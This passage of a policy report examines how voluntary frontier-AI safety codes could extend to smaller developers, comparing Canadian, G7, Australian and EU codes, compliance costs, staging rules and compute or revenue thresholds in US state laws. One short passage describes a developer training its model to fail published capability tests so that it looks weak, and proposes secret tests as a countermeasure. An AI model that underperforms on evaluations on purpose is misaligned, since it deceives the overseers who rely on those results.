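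Exempting some developers could shift risky work to them without anyone breaking a commitment. A large company that has promised to test its own models might pay a small, exempt partner to release a version with fewer safeguards. Researchers who find the safety rules tiresome could leave for a start-up that hasn't signed the commitments, and customers who dislike a model's refusals could follow them.

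Companies respond to exemptions based on size. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found that unusually many French firms stay just below fifty employees, the size at which many additional labour regulations begin. This is only indirect evidence for what AI companies would do, because limiting hiring is different from handing dangerous work to a smaller firm.

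The cost of training a frontier model limits how much work can move to developers outside the commitments. Modifying an existing model costs far less, so that work could move easily. Organisers could partly close this gap without covering every developer by making each signatory responsible for the models it finances or licenses to others. That would not cover a small developer working independently on an open-weight model.

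### How broad codes work in practice

Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI (Government of Canada, 2023) lists 18 measures. It gives different duties to organisations that develop systems and those that manage their operation, and it adds duties for systems that are widely available.

| | Measures for any advanced generative system | Measures if the system is available for public use |
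|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 | 16 |
| Managers | 5 | 6 |

A manager's five basic duties are to set up a risk management framework, share information, assess possible harms, monitor the system for harmful uses, and make clear to users that they are dealing with AI when they might mistake it for a person. A developer must also test the system, attack it to find weaknesses, check its training data and keep a record of incidents. If the system is for public use, the developer must also arrange third-party audits before release and publish information about the system's capabilities, limitations and training data.

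A ten-person developer with a public chatbot therefore has the same list of duties as a multinational. How much each must do can differ, because the code asks for "proportionate" risk management, safeguards and cybersecurity. Each company decides what is proportionate to its own risks, which makes the code easier for a small firm to accept but harder for anyone else to check. The measures don't specify which tests a company must run or what result would be unacceptable, and they include nothing like the Seoul promise to withhold a model if the company cannot keep its risks below a threshold.

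By March 2025 the code had 46 signatories, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The announcement also introduced a guide to help managers apply the code, which was then about eighteen months old. The signatories include Cohere, which trains its own models, but also the bank CIBC, the payments company Mastercard and Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. A code open to everyone has attracted many organisations that pose little severe risk, but not the companies with the most capable models.

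The G7's Hiroshima code did better at attracting large developers, though so far it has mainly produced reports. Its 11 recommended actions range from managing risks to labelling AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a voluntary system for reporting on these actions. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 first-round reports received by late November 2025, in which organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections. Eighteen reports came from organisations with at least 250 employees, three from those with 50 to 249, and three from those with fewer than ten. No organisation with 10 to 49 employees took part, although many AI start-ups are about that size.

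The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and larger companies did not consistently write more. In the list of submissions compiled by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's report is 60 pages long, Anthropic's is 10, and one from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, is 22. Large developers often linked to documents they had already published. Smaller ones had fewer to link to and tended to answer directly, giving detail on technical matters such as testing but little on governance. Some also used the report to advertise themselves.

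Bogen and colleagues heard that small and medium-sized companies may lack the staff and policy knowledge to take part, even if they want to. A company that builds on someone else's model may also be unable to answer questions about training data, because only the original developer knows the answers. TELUS Digital, a large Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, also submitted a report.

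This breadth made the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined those with information about particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans, and they rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether a safeguard worked. The OECD does not review or verify what organisations submit. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part.

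The OECD has since tried to make participation easier, particularly for small and medium-sized companies. Version 2.0, which it launched in May (OECD, 2026), has a simpler format and directs model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to the questions most relevant to them. More than fifty organisations pledged to report. By the end of November the OECD had listed 35 reports for 2026. Ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had supplied none in 2025. The newcomers included small firms but also RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Fewer than half of the organisations on the OECD's list of pledges had reported. Mistral AI and Amazon were among those that had not, although Amazon had reported in October 2025.

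Australia's approach is the broadest because it doesn't depend on companies signing up. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 offered advice to all Australian organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*. About a year later, in October 2025, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* condensed the standard's ten guardrails into six practices and widened the audience to include developers. Under these practices, an organisation should decide who is accountable, plan for the system's effects, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor the system, and keep humans in control. The National AI Centre also published a longer version that marks which practices matter most to developers and which to deployers.

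A small firm can follow most of this advice without hiring specialists. But because there is no list of signatories, nobody can count how many organisations have accepted it or how many comply. Simpler advice was needed. Maddocks, an Australian law firm, cites a 2025 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29 per cent had put responsible practices in place. The new guidance was intended to narrow that gap, though the survey is little evidence of whether it does. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* calls it somewhat surprising that the government replaced its standard so soon, and says the change cast doubt on its earlier plans for mandatory guardrails.

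### What compliance costs a small developer

Cost is the main objection to covering every developer. The available figures come from different settings and can't be combined into a single total, but they give a sense of scale.

Ordinary automated tests are affordable. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al., 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine sets of tasks, such as coding and customer service. Testing for dangerous abilities can require much more. Anthropic supported a trial that tested whether AI helped people do laboratory work in biology. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. A small developer could not repeat such a trial for each release.

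Some safeguards cost less for a company with few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper, reported that filters on a model's inputs and outputs added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run it, and the company has since developed versions that need less computing. The cost of running such filters grows with use, so a small developer pays roughly in proportion to its business. But for security, a company with valuable model parameters to protect needs access controls, monitoring and trained staff even if it has only a hundred customers.

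Documentation also involves large fixed costs. In a 2021 study for the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Commission's own proposal for the Act gave lower figures, with compliance costing €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. These estimates are for systems such as software that screens job applicants. An outside audit of a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything, would probably cost far more.

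The next table applies the higher set-up estimate and the annual maintenance cost to two imaginary companies.

| | Annual revenue | Set-up cost of €330,000 | Maintenance of €71,400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | €20 billion | 0.0017% of revenue | 0.0004% of revenue |
| Small developer | €2 million | 16.5% of revenue | 3.6% of revenue |

The comparison is a little unfair, since a large company has more products and would need a more elaborate system. But even if it spent a hundred times as much on set-up, that would be only 0.17 per cent of its revenue. A start-up with no revenue yet would have to pay with investors' money that it would otherwise spend on its product.

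The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to small firms as well as large ones, offers evidence of what such costs can do. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps entering fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The fall in entry is more worrying than the departures, because some of the missing apps might have become popular.

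Large suppliers may also have gained. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the law took effect, and concentration among those vendors rose by 17 per cent. If AI customers behaved similarly, they might drop a small developer whose compliance they doubted and stay with Google or Microsoft.

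However, a binding law is an imperfect guide to a voluntary code. Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer that finds a voluntary code too expensive will most likely not sign it and stay in business. Apps are also cheap to produce and abandon, and some may have depended on collecting data in ways that the GDPR was meant to stop.

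The comparison becomes closer if customers start to insist on participation. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers could count a G7 report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding. That would give more companies a reason to take part, but a small developer that relies on public contracts might have little choice.

### Scaling duties to risk

Supporters of universal coverage reply that every developer can join without all of them doing the same amount of work. Each might name a responsible person, publish its models' known limitations and report serious incidents. Expensive tests and outside audits would begin only when a model showed signs of dangerous ability. Canada's code partly follows this approach by adding duties for systems available to the public, and the EU's code simplifies some duties for small firms.

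A developer must test a model to find out how risky it is, but for weak models this need not take much work. Anthropic explains that its models now pass most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk is low. A small developer whose model clearly fails the same tests could publish the results and stop there.

The arrangement works less well for a small company that modifies a powerful open-weight model. Its product may inherit enough knowledge to score high on the cheap tests, which would then require expensive ones that the company cannot afford. It could rely on the original developer's tests if its changes had not weakened the safeguards or added dangerous abilities. Anthropic's policy similarly allows one risk analysis to cover a broad category of models, so that a developer need not start again with each release.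 But somebody has to check that a modified model still belongs in the category, and if the small company can't pay for that, the original developer or a public body would have to.

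## The case for extending obligations to smaller developers in stages

Supporters of staged extension think that each of the two earlier views is right at a different time. While a dangerous ability is new, only a few companies have it, and a start-up that pays to test for it will usually find that its own model lacks it. A year or two later, cheaper training and open-weight releases may have put the ability within the start-up's reach, and commitments from six firms would then miss much of the danger. Supporters therefore think the obligations should begin with the leading firms and extend to other developers as abilities spread.

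In a staged approach, organisers announce the later stages at the beginning, which distinguishes it from just starting small. The White House commitments of 2023 grew in three signing rounds, but there was no published rule for who would come next. So a small developer could not prepare for its turn, and outsiders had no grounds for complaint if a further round never came.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a principle that fits this approach: obligations should match the risk a company creates, and companies should have the resources to meet them. These two requirements are compatible for most developers, since a small company usually has a weak model. They conflict when a small company has a dangerous model, because the risk warrants heavy obligations that the company lacks the resources to meet. Most of the disagreement about how to stage obligations concerns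 that case.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a training-compute threshold that rises over time, so that the rules only ever affect a small number of frontier systems. A developer that always stayed two years behind the leaders would never have to comply, even once its models could do what had alarmed people two years earlier. How much that matters depends on whether an ability becomes less dangerous as it becomes common. Skill at finding software flaws may become less dangerous if defenders use it to repair the flaws first. Help with making a pathogen probably won't, unless vaccines and screening improve in the meantime. A rising threshold therefore makes sense for risks like software attacks, but risks like engineered pathogens need a fixed one, which more developers will cross each year.

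### Four ways to stage

The simplest method is to set a date. The leading firms might start now and everyone else in 24 months. The code's drafters decide once, nobody has to measure anything, and small developers know exactly how long they have to prepare. But the drafters have to guess how fast AI capabilities will spread. If capabilities spread faster than they expect, dangerous models appear before the date, and if they spread more slowly, developers of harmless models take on unnecessary work. The drafters can also change the date later, especially if the companies due to join ask them to.

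Organisers can instead stage obligations by size, moving a company to the next stage when its accounts show that its revenue, staff or spending has passed a threshold. Governments often do this in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of American businesses that are exempt from certain record-keeping duties because their annual revenue is below $500,000. Size is easy to verify and gives a fair idea of what a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of danger in AI. A company can raise large sums from investors and train a strong model before it sells anything, and a handful of people can modify an open-weight model and keep most of its abilities.

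Under a capability rule, a model's test results determine when its developer's next stage of obligations begins. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that under the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a capability threshold already triggers stronger security and deployment controls. Organisers could apply similar thresholds to every developer. These track risk more closely than dates or revenue figures, but someone has to run the tests. A developer that tests its own model has an incentive not to test thoroughly, and an outside evaluator needs access and payment. Broad tests can also miss specialised dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

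A capability rule must also specify whether the threshold is fixed or relative to the best models. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a relative threshold, counting as frontier any system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The number of systems that qualify then depends on the pace of progress, because a system a year behind is only slightly weaker than the best if the leaders have barely improved, but much weaker if they have improved quickly. Whether a system qualifies is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

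The remaining method is to bring in every developer at once but add duties gradually, with documentation first and audits later. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) examines this approach for companies that modify other developers' models. Light duties such as registration would help regulators learn who these companies are and what risks they pose, and then decide whether to demand more. The most demanding duty the paper discusses is a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for its intended use.

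Phasing in obligations one duty at a time requires somebody to read the early documents and act on them. The G7 reporting system shows how this process can stall, since developers have filed reports for two years but the OECD does not verify them. The six signatories of the White House accord avoided one part of this problem in December by setting dates for their duties, Reuters reported. But that timetable adds duties only for companies that have already joined.

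### How the EU code combines them

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses all four methods. It has three chapters, which signatories can accept separately.

| Chapter | Whom it concerns | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models, except for free and open-source models without systemic risk | Complete a standard form on each model's design, data, energy use and permitted uses, keep it for ten years, and supply information to companies that build on the model |
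| Copyright | All providers of general-purpose models | Keep a copyright policy, respect website owners' machine-readable refusals when collecting data, and handle complaints |
| Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Write a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, report on each model and on serious incidents |

A model has "systemic risk" under the AI Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and it has a significant impact on the EU market. The European Commission says the Act currently presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer therefore moves from two chapters to three when its model crosses that threshold, however few people the developer employs. Developers that haven't crossed the threshold and don't intend to may still sign the safety chapter and name the models they will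 apply it to.

Duties in the safety chapter also grow with capability. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks each signatory to divide its main risks into measurable tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be above what the current model can do, and the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Signatories may tighten their security as a model's abilities grow. They need not protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

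A company's size affects how it meets the safety duties. The code gives the same concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and to "small mid-caps", the next class up. The EU defines SMEs as companies with fewer than 250 employees and at most €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by ACT, a trade group for small technology companies.

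| Duty | Usual arrangement | Concession for SMEs and small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the EU's AI Office on each model | Full detail | Less detail, as far as size and capacity require |
| Oversee risk at board level | A committee or independent body | One board member may take the main responsibility |
| Monitor risk from day to day | An executive who does not also run research or products | At least one executive with this task |
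| Check that controls work | A senior person supported by internal audit | Periodic assessment by the board |
| Monitor models after release | The company's own resources | Help may be available from the AI Office |

These concessions reduce paperwork and management. A small signatory must still run state-of-the-art evaluations, decide whether its model's risks are acceptable, and hold the model back if they are not. It also has the same deadlines for reporting incidents as a large signatory, including an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. Samwald and colleagues mention that small firms may be exempt from some reporting, but the incident rules contain no such exemption.

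The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act changed little for small model developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added definitions of SMEs and small mid-caps to the Act and gave small mid-caps several concessions previously limited to smaller firms. ACT listed this among the changes it had sought and won. But the main concessions, such as simplified technical documentation, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The amendments did not change the articles on transparency, copyright and safety duties for general-purpose models, and the code had already treated small mid-caps like SMEs since 2025.

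In the 2026 text, the European Parliament and Council clarify that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of compliance. The law firm UGGC Avocats had written in *AI Act* (2025) that signing should create one. Signing gives a small developer an easier way to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still find it non-compliant.

### Who signed which chapters

Separate chapters allowed xAI to accept the safety duties while rejecting the rest. The company said that other parts of the AI Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). If the code had been a single text, organisers might have lost xAI's signature or weakened the copyright provisions to get it. Google signed all three chapters despite warning that the rules could slow Europe's development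 of AI. Meta had announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any of them.

The European Commission's list has since shrunk from 28 full signatories in April 2026 to 21 by 9 September. AI Studio Delta joined, but eight others were no longer listed, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Accexible. The Commission gave no reason on its page. Fines became possible between those two dates, which might have made some small signatories reconsider, but some of the eight may never have provided a general-purpose model. All the larger signatories stayed, as did smaller developers such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs.

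A company can sign or withdraw at any time. The European Commission says that when the AI Office updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign the new version, so each revision that adds a stage gives companies an occasion to leave.

### The three EU dates

Duties for providers placing new models on the market began on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which gives them time to reconstruct records they may not have kept during training.

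In the year between the first two dates, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet fully implemented the code. Signatories needed some leeway because the Commission published the code only 23 days before the duties began.

These dates apply to large and small developers alike. A start-up releasing its first general-purpose model in September 2025 owed transparency and copyright duties as soon as Google did. The EU used the dates to phase in enforcement and deal with older models, and it used model capability to decide which developers owe the expensive duties.

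### A developer of sixty people

An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a code takes effect for the leading firms in month 0. A developer with 60 employees stays outside it, and in month 10 its newest model becomes able to give dangerous help with biological weapons. The developer's revenue is €8 million in its first year and doubles every year after that.

Under the calendar rule, all remaining developers join after 24 months. Under the revenue rule, a company joins at the end of the first year its revenue exceeds €50 million. Under the capability rule, it joins 90 days after its model reaches the dangerous level.

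| Rule | Duties begin | Gap after month 10 | Duties begin if the model never becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Month 24 | 14 months | Month 24 |
| Revenue | Month 48 | 38 months | Month 48 |
| Capability | Month 13 | 3 months | Never |

The capability rule does best in both cases because it covers the dangerous model soonest and does not cover the harmless one. The revenue rule does worst with the dangerous model, and its result depends heavily on the invented figures. A threshold of €10 million would cover the company from month 24. If revenue never exceeded €8 million, the duties would never begin under either threshold. The EU's definition of a small firm lets a growing company keep that status until it has exceeded the limits for two consecutive years, and a similar rule here would delay the start to month 60.

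However, the table is based on somebody noticing the dangerous ability in month 10. If the company doesn't test its model until month 18, its duties under the capability rule start in month 21, only three months before they would under the calendar rule. If nobody ever tests the model, those duties never start. A capability rule for heavy duties therefore needs at least one light duty that applies to everyone from month 0, such as a quick test before each release.

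Even three months may be too long, because the company could publish the model's parameters in month 11, and imposing duties later would not recover the downloaded copies. Organisers could forbid release during the notice period or start the 90 days at a lower warning level. If the model passed that level in month 7, the full duties would begin in month 10, just as it became dangerous.

The EU code sets its deadline before release instead of allowing a notice period afterwards. A developer must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. The company of sixty would have to do this too, with the concessions for small firms, if it had trained its model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But if it had modified someone else's model using far less computing power, the presumption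 of systemic risk might not apply. The company might then have duties only under the code's first two chapters, unless the Commission decided that the model posed a systemic risk. A rule based on computing power can therefore take effect too late, much as a rule based on revenue can.

Organisers could combine the rules to limit such mistakes. Every developer might document its models and run the quick test from month 0, and take on the heavier duties as soon as the test showed danger. At month 24, all developers that had not yet triggered those duties could undergo an independent check. A developer of harmless models would pay for one check instead of permanent audits, and a developer that had avoided testing would have its model examined independently within two years.

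### Companies that stay just below a threshold

Critics worry that developers will deliberately stay below the threshold for the next stage, as some French firms appear to do by stopping just short of fifty employees. A voluntary code gives developers a particular reason to do this, because a company below the threshold can show customers that it has signed while having only the light duties.

The more the next stage costs, the more a company is tempted to stay below its threshold. Suppose that a company keeps 10 cents of profit from each additional euro of revenue, and that crossing a €50 million threshold adds €1 million a year in costs. The company would need €60 million in revenue to recover those costs, so if it could reach only €55 million, it would do better to stop at the threshold. If organisers split the same costs into five steps of €200,000, each at a different revenue level,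 more companies would be near a threshold, but none would gain by holding back more than €2 million in revenue.

The EU's small mid-cap category is one such step. The European Parliament and Council took the definition from a 2025 Commission recommendation and added it to the AI Act to ease the transition for companies that outgrow SME status, which would otherwise face the rules for large enterprises all at once. The category also creates a new cutoff at 750 employees. Companies could still try to split into several small ones, but organisers can prevent this by counting connected companies together. The 2026 amendments limit one concession, simplified quality management for high-risk systems, to SMEs without partner or linked companies.

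Under a capability threshold, a company can avoid the next stage by keeping its model too weak to help with a biological weapon, but that is also what the organisers want. The risk is that a company will instead make its model look weak, perhaps by training it to fail the published tests. Evaluators can reduce that risk by keeping some tests secret and by examining the model with its safeguards switched off.

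### Stages that organisers postpone

The EU's AI Act shows that later stages can be delayed. Under the original Act, duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved them back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and gave high-risk products such as medical devices an extra year, until 2 August 2028. The new dates took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026). Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had bet on a delay benefited, so both will have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

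Lobbying isn't the only explanation for the delay. The European Parliament and Council blamed missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, and companies can hardly comply with standards that don't exist. Organisers of a voluntary code can avoid this problem by finishing each stage's forms and tests before announcing its date. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on time even though the accompanying code of practice was late. The AI Office was lenient about incomplete compliance for a year, so companies had to start work on time but didn't have to finish it by then.

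Organisers could also make the next stage start automatically unless they publicly decide to delay it, give reasons and set a new date. That would not bind companies that had not signed the code. In the EU, the AI Act applies to providers whether or not they sign, but in a purely voluntary scheme they could ignore the date. Organisers would do better to ask smaller developers to sign at the start for duties that begin later. A start-up with a weak model might accept obligations that seem remote, though it could still withdraw once they became expensive. Government contracts or insurance that required a current signature would give it a reason to stay.

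### Standards that do not fit later signatories

When smaller developers join, they will have to follow practices that the leading firms have already shaped. This is partly true by definition under the EU code, whose glossary describes "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best. Those providers are the companies that build the most advanced models. The code also requires evaluations to be at least state-of-the-art, a standard that rises whenever the leaders improve their methods. A developer that joins in 2029 may therefore face a harder task than OpenAI did in 2025, with far fewer people to do it.

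Small firms had a say in the drafting. ACT (2024) asked for clear concessions for SMEs and templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. The final code includes the concessions and a standard documentation form. The Commission says the process, led by thirteen independent experts, had more than 1,400 participants. Those numbers don't measure how much influence small firms had, but the drafting was much more open than that of the White House accord, which two of its signatories drafted or helped to shape in about a week.

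Organisers can also specify the result and let companies choose the method. Signatories of the EU code may replace many of the listed security measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, for example if their organisation or computer systems differ from the usual ones. A company with sixty employees that rents all its computing power could do this, but it would still have to persuade the AI Office that its alternative was good enough, which may take more expertise than following the list.

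Companies that modify other developers' models need more than flexibility. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that they may accidentally switch off safety features, or lack the access to the original model that they need to protect it properly. The 2026 amendments deal with a similar problem in high-risk systems. When a company changes another company's AI system in a way that makes the company the new responsible provider, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

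A voluntary code could ask leading signatories to help smaller ones in the same way, without that exception. Organisers could also review the standards shortly before each new group joins and include some of that group's members in the review. The AI Office has promised to review the EU code at least every two years, but it has not tied those reviews to the arrival of new developers. A small company whose model crosses the threshold between reviews would have to apply the existing text, even if the drafters had not considered companies like it.

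## How to decide which developers are covered

Unless a code covers every developer, its organisers need a rule for deciding whom to approach and which duties each signatory takes on. They can use the same five tests as a legislature: training compute, revenue, research spending, measured capability, and a company's role in the supply chain. Lawmakers have had to define their tests precisely, so statutes are the best place to see how each test works and fails.

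Ideally, a test would pick out the developers whose models are dangerous, but it also has to be usable. *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a California Department of Technology web page on the state's law, lists what the department must consider when it reviews the law's definitions: whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour counting computing operations or dollars, which are only loosely related to danger.

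### The thresholds in four laws

The European Union and three American states have enacted coverage rules for advanced models.

| Law | Basic duties | Heavier duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models of at least 10²³ FLOP | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any others the AI Office designates | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | The same developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
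| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the EU's lower threshold and the AI Office's power to designate smaller models. New York's legislature originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a test of more than $100 million in computing costs, but the final version follows California's definitions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

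The two American tiers carry very different duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer that has passed only the compute threshold to publish a short report with each new model. The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and contact details, but needn't mention danger. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only a developer that also has revenue above $500 million has further duties: to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

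The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose 2028 revenue passed $500 million in March would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

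The EU's presumption, set at 10²⁵ FLOP, covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10²⁶, according to estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two figures. CSIS infers that the American threshold would reach only xAI and OpenAI. The true number of developers is probably higher, because developers seldom publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. A company usually knows whether it has passed the threshold, but others may find that hard to confirm.

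### Training compute

A developer can calculate training compute from the number of chips it used, their speed and how long they ran. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one.

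This test has several advantages. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops held in 2023, noted that training compute was fairly easy to define and measure, and that it correlated strongly with ability among models of the same type. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most small developers. And because a company has to plan such a run, it knows in advance that a rule will apply.

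However, a fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a historical rate at which efficiency doubled every 16 months. If that continued, developers could match the ability of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with only 10²⁵ FLOP after about four and a half years. If efficiency doubled every eight months instead, it would take just over two years. The threshold would then miss some strong models, and as computing costs fell, it would also cover a growing number of weaker ones.

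Developers can also dispute what counts toward the total. Toner and Fist compared the problem with American rules that require banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer may have used another model to generate training data, restarted a failed run from an earlier point, or tried a technique that added nothing to the model. Including or excluding any of these could move a model across the threshold.

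California and Illinois settle part of this by counting fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the original run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ afterwards. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ qualifies the model, though the original run alone would not have.

But California also defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. So, as under the EU's presumption, a start-up that uses little computing power of its own to modify a downloaded model seems not to be covered.

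### Why compute has become a weaker guide

Governments chose compute thresholds when most of a model's ability came from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that people then expected pretraining to use about 99 per cent of the training budget. More computation in pretraining generally meant a better model. Three changes have weakened that relationship.

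The wider use of reinforcement learning could make training compute a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming, and the training process reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. By 2025, industry observers thought that all the training after pretraining took 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. Many people in the industry expected reinforcement learning to add more ability with relatively little compute, in which case two models with the same training compute could differ widely in ability. Total training compute could become somewhat more informative again if it includes reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning grows to dominate training budgets.

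Models can also now spend longer reasoning when someone uses them. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked through a problem before answering and did better on many tasks when it had more time. Those extra operations happen after training, so they aren't included in the total used by the laws. A company can also divide a large task among dozens or hundreds of small models. Each model might be far below the threshold, but together they can do things that none could do alone.

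The third change is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a strong model's answers to a large number of questions. The smaller model can acquire much of the stronger one's skill without repeating its expensive training, so it may be highly capable even though its own training used little compute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) lists distillation among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete.

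An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that had cost at least $5 million in computing power. CSIS suggests this was probably a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. The final Act has no such rule, and CSIS thinks the rule would have failed if developers had found another way to make small models powerful. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. They think o3-mini is unlikely to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

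A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to find companies attempting the largest models, but falling below it has become much weaker evidence that a model is harmless.

### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest of the five tests to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. The American state laws use it only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties, so a supermarket with $10 billion in sales has no duties under them unless it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

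Those laws count all of a company's revenue, not just its income from AI, plus the revenue of any affiliates (companies under common control). A large group therefore cannot escape the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. But it might pay for a start-up's model training while holding too small a stake to control the start-up, which would still count as small.

A revenue rule also misses a well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything yet. And because it uses past revenue, a company that grows quickly this year does not change category until next January.

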